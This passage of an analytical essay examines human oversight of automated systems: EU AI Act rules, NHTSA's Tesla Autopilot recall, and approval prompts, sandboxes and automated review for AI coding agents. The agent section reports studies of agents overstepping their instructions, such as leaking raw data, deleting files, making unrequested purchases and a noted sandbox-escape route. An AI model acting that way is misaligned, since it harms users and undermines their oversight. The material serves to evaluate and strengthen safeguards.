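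Langer and colleagues point out that testing is expensive, requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and may produce results that do not apply to another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where the checklist's results are unclear.

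That compromise could miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A company with a training certificate, an override function and a stop button would clearly pass. It would be safer to decide by severity, as FDA does with critical tasks, and require a test wherever a missed error could cause serious harm.

Some errors are also hard to define. A biopsy can establish whether a radiologist missed a cancer, but no such test shows which applicant was best for a job. Langer and colleagues add that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A hiring test could still include factual errors, such as a résumé from which the software has dropped a degree. Discrimination is harder to test this way because it may not be visible in any single case. If a tool rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones, a recruiter who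 reviews one application at a time may find each rejection plausible. Regular statistics on rejections by age group would reveal the pattern without relying on the recruiter to notice it.

### The dispute over human oversight rules

Some scholars think laws such as Article 14 are a mistake. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies legitimize flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject, and when the system does harm, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output.

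Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if four conditions hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists them as causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough to judge it), self-control (being able to act on that judgment) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Whether these conditions hold depends on the technology, the person and the working environment.

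The conditions help identify why oversight failed. In the Braemar recall, technicians never received some of the heart recordings, so they lacked epistemic access, and more training would not have helped. An exhausted radiologist may have the right scan, full authority and good intentions but lack the self-control, in this technical sense, to keep searching.

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act address causal power through the override function and the overseer's authority, and epistemic access through training and interpretable output. They address motives much less, which leaves a gap. An employer could give a recruiter full authority to overrule the software and then pay a bonus for every application the recruiter closes. "Necessary support" in Article 26 might be broad enough to rule that out, but a deployer would have to infer a good deal from the phrase.

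Starting from these problems of competence and incentives, Johann Laux argues in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust" that the rules should assume overseers may fail and should include checks on them, such as limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. In 2025, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued that the automation bias provision, a duty to enable awareness of the bias, does not adequately address how design and working context cause it. They say European standards should draw on research about how people work with AI.

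Recent papers continue to both criticize and defend Article 14. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the article assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, whereas studies have found that they do so poorly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defends the article's emphasis on effectiveness by comparing it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. On a simple reading, a company can satisfy Article 22 by having a person take part in each decision. The paper argues that someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may protect people better than someone who approves every decision as a formality. But it acknowledges that a threshold for effectiveness is hard to set when nobody has defined what is safe enough.

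Another possibility is to hold providers liable when a system's design makes effective oversight difficult. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes an argument that the law could treat such a system as a defective product. This would give providers a reason to improve the interface instead of blaming the reviewer, though a court would still need some way to tell whether a failure came from bad design or a careless user.

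Green's claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively is too strong as a general rule. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial often overruled the software's most urgent flags, but the primary care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors. Whether oversight works therefore has to be determined for each task.

The warning about legitimacy is harder to answer because it applies even if some oversight works well. If a law accepts a training certificate as proof, a hospital whose doctors catch 10% of errors gets the same approval as one whose doctors catch 80%. Langer and colleagues similarly argue that under vague standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices after the fact. Green and many defenders of oversight would agree that the remedy is to test the arrangement. They differ mainly on whether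 an organization should be allowed to use the system before it has the test results.

### The law as of December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It changed the dates on which the high-risk rules, including Articles 9, 14 and 26, begin to apply:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
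|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The wording of the three articles did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reforms more cosmetic than real and says that the EU mainly gained time. The delay addresses neither Raposo's complaint that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems nor the concern, suggested by Green's criticism, that it accepts too little evidence.

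Some other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices and a general duty to support AI literacy among staff. The Omnibus weakened the literacy duty. Under the new text, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy or guarantee any particular level for any individual. Once Article 26 applies, the people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training.

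The new rules will not apply to many older systems for years. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. This gives providers a reason to delay major improvements, including changes that would make errors easier to spot.

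Medical devices remain fully under the AI Act, although their manufacturers had lobbied against it. Software generally counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, which covers devices in Class IIa and above. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, says it had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the European Parliament had proposed such a change, but the final agreement left it out. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the machinery law, where they should apply by August 2, 2028.

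The practical difference for device manufacturers may be smaller than the lobbying suggests. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from an association of notified bodies, explains that the AI requirements would otherwise have moved into device law rather than disappeared. Manufacturers can also combine the two sets of paperwork and go through a single assessment. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) still describes dual compliance as a reality and expects the continuing reform of device law to add further AI requirements.

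The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the application of particular AI Act duties where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. For medical devices, Article 9 is a plausible candidate because the MDR already contains almost the same ranking of controls. Article 14 is a weaker candidate because the MDR has no equivalent list of what an overseer must be able to do. The Commission cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals will have to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI whatever the Commission decides about manufacturers.

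## The Tesla Autopilot recall and the supervising driver

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers supervising it. The defect was in the arrangement for human oversight rather than in a broken part, so the case is relevant to any AI system that depends on a person to step in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had investigated Autopilot for more than two years before the recall and later opened a second inquiry into whether Tesla's remedy worked.

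### What the driver has to do

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system, which NHTSA defines as one that can control steering and speed at the same time while the driver remains "fully and continuously engaged" in driving.

The car acts without waiting for the driver's approval, so the driver has to notice and correct any mistake before the car hits something.

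The car checked that drivers were supervising by measuring whether their hands were on the steering wheel, a test that some drivers found easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). The first death came in 2016, when a Tesla in Florida drove beneath a tractor-trailer crossing its path. NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash without seeking a recall. It opened another investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022, NHTSA widened that investigation to examine whether Autopilot was undermining the driver's supervision.

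### What NHTSA learned from 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or because they had too little data. The other 467 included 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 145 in which the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.

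In the remaining 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer unintentionally. Turning the wheel hard enough disengaged Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

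| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds, so in over half of these crashes the driver had a lot of room to brake. In 135 incidents where the car recorded the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway, much as in the Florida crash seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

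Like the injury reports for medical AI, these figures can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they leave out the times drivers noticed a hazard Autopilot missed and took over. NHTSA also says it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other manufacturers, because Tesla's cars report crashes differently and don't report all of them. The review therefore doesn't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

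Tesla's attention checks were measuring the wrong thing. Drivers crashed while "fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", so the system had counted them as engaged. A driver can pass a sensor check by resting a hand on the wheel without watching the road, just as a person can click through an approval gate without looking at what they are approving.

### Weak checks on a permissive system

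NHTSA compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took more control of the car than its rivals, but its checks on the driver were weak. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), calls this mismatch a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It lists at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

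Autopilot resisted when drivers turned the wheel, and Autosteer switched off if they persisted. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused lane-keeping while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. A Tesla driver who made a small correction had to switch Autosteer back on, which NHTSA says can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Document-review software could have the same fault if correcting one sentence of an AI draft meant losing the rest of it.

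NHTSA also objected to the name. "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rivals used words such as "assist" and "team".

Tesla did not accept this analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that it recalled the cars voluntarily "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. The report describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must keep both hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene as needed. According to a news report on the website of FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself.

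Tesla and NHTSA can both cite the same evidence. If a truck was visible for ten seconds, Tesla can argue that a driver who followed the instructions would have stopped. NHTSA argues that the inattention was foreseeable, so a system that needs constant supervision must be designed to keep the driver attentive. Medical device rules support NHTSA's argument, and Tesla had years of crashes from which to learn how drivers actually behave.

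### The remedy, sorted by rank

Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts. The table sorts them by the medical device ranks, which have no legal force for cars.

| Change | Closest rank | What still depends on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Larger warning text, higher on the screen in two models | Protective measure (alert) | Seeing the warning and responding |
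| Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on | Protective measure (alert) | Responding to the prompt |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway | Protective measure (alert) | Responding to the prompt |
| One-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs for inattention | Protective measure that acts by itself | Paying attention until the suspension starts |
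| Option that makes a steering override cancel cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Safer design | Switching the option on in existing cars, then taking control |

The suspension is the firmest of the first four because a driver can't ignore it. But it removes Autopilot only after repeated lapses, any of which could end in a crash, so its main value may be as a deterrent.

The last change alters the design by removing the state in which the car holds its speed while nobody steers, so a driver no longer has to know that it exists. Tesla weakened this change by making it optional. Owners of recalled cars had to find the setting in a menu, and NHTSA found that a driver could change it back while driving.

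The list does not include a limit on where Autosteer works. Tesla states in its filing that the feature is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", which have ramps instead of intersections, except when it runs with a separate feature for city streets. NHTSA had named drivers' ability to turn on Autopilot on other roads as one of the problems to fix. Tesla responded with the stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs, so drivers could still use Autosteer on those roads if they satisfied the checks.

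A road limit would have been a design-level control because the software would have blocked Autosteer on excluded roads. It would have kept Autosteer off highways with cross traffic, such as the one in Warrenton, and probably off the North Carolina road where a Model Y hit a young pedestrian getting off a school bus in March 2023. But it would not have prevented crashes into emergency vehicles parked on controlled-access highways, and drivers who used Autosteer carefully on other roads would have lost it there. NHTSA's published summary doesn't divide the 467 crashes by type of road, so it's impossible to say how many a limit would have prevented.

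### Whether the remedy worked

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, which include 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. None of the 20 involved a reported injury. They divide among the three types in almost exactly the old proportions:

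| Crash type | In the original investigation | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car struck something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver unknowingly cancelled the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

If the remedy had worked much better against one type of crash than another, the proportions should have shifted. Twenty crashes are too few to rule out such a difference, and the proportions would also stay the same if every type had become rarer by the same percentage.

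A fair comparison of crashes before and after the recall needs the number of crashes per mile driven on Autopilot, with and without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week. In the last year of the original review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types, or 18 a month, compared with 20 in the first four and a half months after the recall began. The later rate was lower, but the count was preliminary and included only cars that had received the update, which spread through the fleet over several months.

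NHTSA also tested the cars at its own research center. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This result does not show how well the remedy works with the camera uncovered, but a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. NHTSA seems to have had a related concern. For parts of the remedy, it asked Tesla whether the company had validated the design with human participants and whether it had predicted what percentage of crashes the change would prevent. FDA expects medical device manufacturers to have this kind of evidence before they rely on a new warning. When NHTSA asked, on May 6, 2024, Tesla had already reported installing the remedy in 1.8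 million cars.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a visit to a repair shop could match that rate, but it does not measure how many drivers now watch the road. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list of the agency's cases, still showed RQ24-009 as open in April 2026, two years after it began.

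### Whether monitoring makes drivers attentive

NHTSA's crash data and tests give independent reason to doubt the checks Tesla used, but they don't measure attention directly. They also can't show whether a better monitor, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, would have prevented the same crashes.

NHTSA requested the number of warnings along with the mileage, but a fall in warnings per mile would be hard to interpret. Drivers might be watching the road more, or they might have learned to touch the wheel just often enough to avoid warnings. The manufacturer can also reduce warnings by requiring less of drivers. Autobody News' *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe* reports that NHTSA wrote to Tesla in July 2023, during the investigation, about a configuration that let drivers travel for "extended periods" without a prompt to apply force to the wheel.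 A car with that setting would produce few warnings even if its driver was distracted.

A better test would measure how quickly drivers respond when the car fails to react to a hazard. Researchers could run it in a simulator or on a closed track, with failures rare enough that drivers don't expect them. They could then compare drivers who have the new monitoring with drivers who have the old. Tesla could add evidence from ordinary driving, because its cars can record the road ahead and the moment the driver brakes. That evidence would include near misses, which crash reports leave out.

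### Full Self-Driving and the driver who was not warned

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers on city streets as well as highways. It is still partial automation, and Tesla states on its website that it requires active supervision. NHTSA has two investigations of it that also concern what the driver knows.

The first is about poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. By then, the agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to conditions such as glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The alleged defect is that the software doesn't detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and so doesn't warn the driver properly.

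NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they were responsible for stepping in. It asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and to provide any studies behind the decision. Only months before the update, Tesla had promised more prominent alerts for Autopilot. The quieter alert may be justified, since people learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often.

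The letter also quotes Tesla's publicity. When a driver asked on X whether he could text while using the system, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso while the car drove itself. NHTSA asked whether such posts imply more automation than the car has, and which activities Tesla considers acceptable behind the wheel. Instructions to supervise are information for safety, and they are unlikely to work if the company's chief executive publicly contradicts them. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some of them.

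NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) reports that documented violations rose from 58 to 80 within two months. Among other things, NHTSA is examining whether the car warns the driver adequately. A driver approaching a red light may assume that the car is about to brake, and may have only a second or two to react once it's clear that it won't.

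*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes in July 2026 that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes later filings, including redactions that limit what the public can learn from them. Like the earlier counts, these reports don't show who or what caused each crash, and they mean little without the number of miles driven.

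Tesla says Full Self-Driving makes driving safer. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that called the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. NHTSA had already identified a weakness in Tesla's published Autopilot figures, which typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record.

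### Cars with no supervising driver

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so no safety claim about them can depend on a driver's attention. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent analysis would be stronger evidence, but this figure does measure harm from the whole system. Tesla's recall filing has no comparable figure for a car and its supervising driver together.

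The 82% figure doesn't show that Tesla could make its cars safer by removing the driver. Waymo designed its cars to drive without a human and limits where they operate, whereas a Tesla on Autopilot relies on the driver to handle hazards that it can't. If Tesla's software stayed the same, its cars would be less safe with no driver than with an inattentive one.

Driverless cars also make mistakes that a person might have caught. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might pass stopped school buses with flashing lights, and said a software update had already fixed the fault. NHTSA opened a query into that remedy in November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because some had entered a construction closure.

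In both cases, the company has to correct the car. NHTSA can judge the school bus fix by whether the cars stop for buses, which is much easier to observe than whether two million drivers are paying attention. California responded by restricting the roads the cars may use, the kind of limit that Tesla left out of its remedy.

Tesla has also begun running some cars without a supervising driver. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. A passenger can't correct a Cybercab's steering, so louder alerts would not remedy a fault in its driving.

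### What carries over to slower kinds of oversight

A driver may have two to ten seconds to notice a hazard and act, while someone reviewing a loan decision or a draft letter often has minutes. The reviewer can look again, ask a colleague or send the work back. The software can also hold an output until someone has checked it, which isn't possible in a car at highway speed. NHTSA's reaction times therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors a reviewer will miss.

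But extra time helps only if people use it. Many of the Tesla drivers had plenty of time by the standards of driving and still did nothing. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages didn't have to react within seconds, yet they missed two-thirds of the errors.

The driver's task is easier than the reviewer's in one respect, because anyone who looks up will recognize a truck across the road as a danger, while a reviewer can read a wrong diagnosis with full attention and still find it plausible. A camera that makes drivers watch the road could therefore prevent many frontal crashes, but using one to monitor a reviewer would show only that the person had looked at the screen.

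NHTSA's finding about mismatched controls also applies to other AI systems. The more a system does without prompting, the less its user has to do and the easier it becomes to stop watching. A developer that extends a system to new tasks should therefore test again whether users still catch its errors, and block the tasks where they don't. Under this rule, Tesla would have had to show that drivers stay attentive on roads with cross traffic before letting them use Autosteer there.

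Other developers could also copy NHTSA's way of investigating. For each crash, investigators worked out when the hazard became visible and what the driver did next. A hospital could do the same for each AI error that reached a patient by checking whether the evidence of the error was on the doctor's screen, how long the doctor had it open, and whether the doctor looked at the original record before approving. If the evidence was never on the screen, more reminders to pay attention would not have helped. If it was there and doctors regularly approved within seconds, the review step was failing in the same way as Tesla's steering-wheel check.

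## Approval prompts and built-in limits in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or buy things. Unlike Tesla's Autopilot, many agents ask for the user's approval before taking some of these actions, with a prompt that describes what the agent is about to do and lets the user allow or refuse it.

Most of the published data concern coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex, a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox is a design-level control that limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy relies on the user and sets when the agent must ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the network is off by default and the agent can typically touch only the current workspace. The agent needs approval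 to go beyond these limits, and the user can approve one action or every action of that type for the session, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*.

### What an approval prompt asks of the user

The user has to notice that a request deserves attention, understand it, foresee its effects, and refuse it if they would be bad.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the more approval prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each.

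Understanding takes expertise. Claude Code could start out with prompts because most of its users were developers who can read commands. Anthropic chose a different approach for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because someone who doesn't program can't judge a line like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`. (It deletes every file ending in .tmp in a folder and its subfolders.)

Even an expert may be unable to foresee what a command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. This command runs whatever instructions the project contains, so it is harmless in one workspace and destructive in another, and nobody can tell which from the text of the prompt.

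The information missing from an approval prompt can also lie in the agent's earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, but the file contains data the user didn't want to send.

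Refusing has a drawback too, because it interrupts the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going rather than growing trust.

If the agent were a medical device, all four would be critical tasks when it asks to delete files permanently, send out confidential data or make a large payment, because a failure at any of them lets the action through. None would be critical when it asks to make an edit that the user can easily undo.

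### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and infers that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

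Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

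Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

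Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They show that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention entirely, but people who approve everything in advance have few other ways to intervene. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The published list of reasons has no separate category for stopping a harmful action. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

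Relying on people to step in when something looks wrong also fails if the problem isn't noticeable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily identified faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without close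 review, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code it writes.

Built-in limits reduce the number of approval prompts. When Anthropic let Claude Code write freely inside its workspace but blocked network access by default, prompts fell by 84%. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

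### Whether a high approval rate means carelessness

A reviewer can approve nearly every request and still catch most of the harmful ones when few requests are harmful. A 97% approval rate would be perfect if the 3% that users refused were exactly the harmful requests. If only one request in 1,000 was harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, a separate AI agent, approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot, or 99%. In a separate test, it refused about 90% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

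To find out whether users are careless, researchers need to know what share of harmful requests and what share of harmless requests users approve. Researchers plant the harmful requests, as they plant errors in seeded-error tests.

Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

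The testers had less to lose than they would on their own projects, so ordinary users may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check called auto mode, and did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused. But the commands were obviously dangerous, so the low detection rate is strong evidence that many testers were not reading the prompts.

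Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused only six (5%). If human and automated errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding a tired human reviewer after the automated check would therefore have stopped very few additional commands in this test.

Hossain and colleagues measured both shares. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

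| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

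With the short description, participants approved far more harmless requests than unsafe ones, so they weren't clicking at random. Most of the improvement came from giving them facts they had lacked. The further gain from organizing those facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they saw unsafe requests far more often than most users would.

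In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) simulated a day of errands for people outside the software industry. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

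Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, and overall they blocked only about 40% of all excessive actions. A rule blocks an action without further attention from the user only if the user is willing to choose "never".

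Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would appreciate. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Yan's figures measure how often people keep an agent to its assigned task rather than how often they prevent harm.

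Detection rates in the three studies were 13.6%, 45% (with the conventional prompt) and 59.6%. Bad requests were rarest in the study with the lowest rate. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that rarity caused the difference, but that possibility is a good reason not to apply the higher rates to ordinary use.

### The alternatives, sorted by rank

Prompts are only one way to limit what an agent can damage. The table sorts the choices by the medical device ranks:

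| Safeguard | Closest rank | Example | What still depends on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a capability | Safer design | An email agent with no delete function | Deciding what to leave out |
| Limited permissions | Protective measure that acts by itself | A folder where the agent can write but not delete | Setting the limits and refusing bad requests to exceed them |
| Reversible actions and backups | Protective measure, partly automatic | Automatic copies of files before each change | Noticing the damage while it is still possible to undo it |
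| Spending limit | Protective measure that acts by itself | A payment card that declines purchases over $20 | Catching unwanted purchases below the limit |
| Automated review | Protective measure that acts by itself | A second AI model that blocks dangerous commands | Catching what the model misses |
| Approval prompt | Protective measure (alert) | "Allow this command?" | Noticing, understanding, foreseeing and refusing |
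| Warning in the documentation | Information for safety | A statement that a sandbox does not eliminate risk | Reading, remembering and acting on it |

Several of these are already in use. By default, the code editor Zed prevents its agent's terminal from writing outside the project or using the network. Cowork can mount a folder so that Claude can read and write files but not delete them. The warning in the last row comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

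File and network limits work best together. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with network access could send out sensitive files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape its sandbox and gain network access.

Automated review is the least certain of the safeguards that act by themselves, because the reviewing model can be wrong. An early version of auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic said this might be worse than careful manual review, though better than no review. Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, so auto mode may not account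 for the whole difference.

The ability to undo mistakes reduces the severity of harm rather than its probability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover. People are more likely to report serious mishaps than minor ones, so the share among all mishaps is probably lower.

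Zhong and colleagues built a file system that takes snapshots as an agent works and holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. However, no file system can take back a leaked password, and the user still has to spot a bad change before accepting it.

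A spending limit caps the loss, but it applies whether or not the user wants the purchase. In Yan's simulated day, a $20 per-purchase limit would have blocked the lounge pass but not the $12 travel insurance the agent also tried to add.

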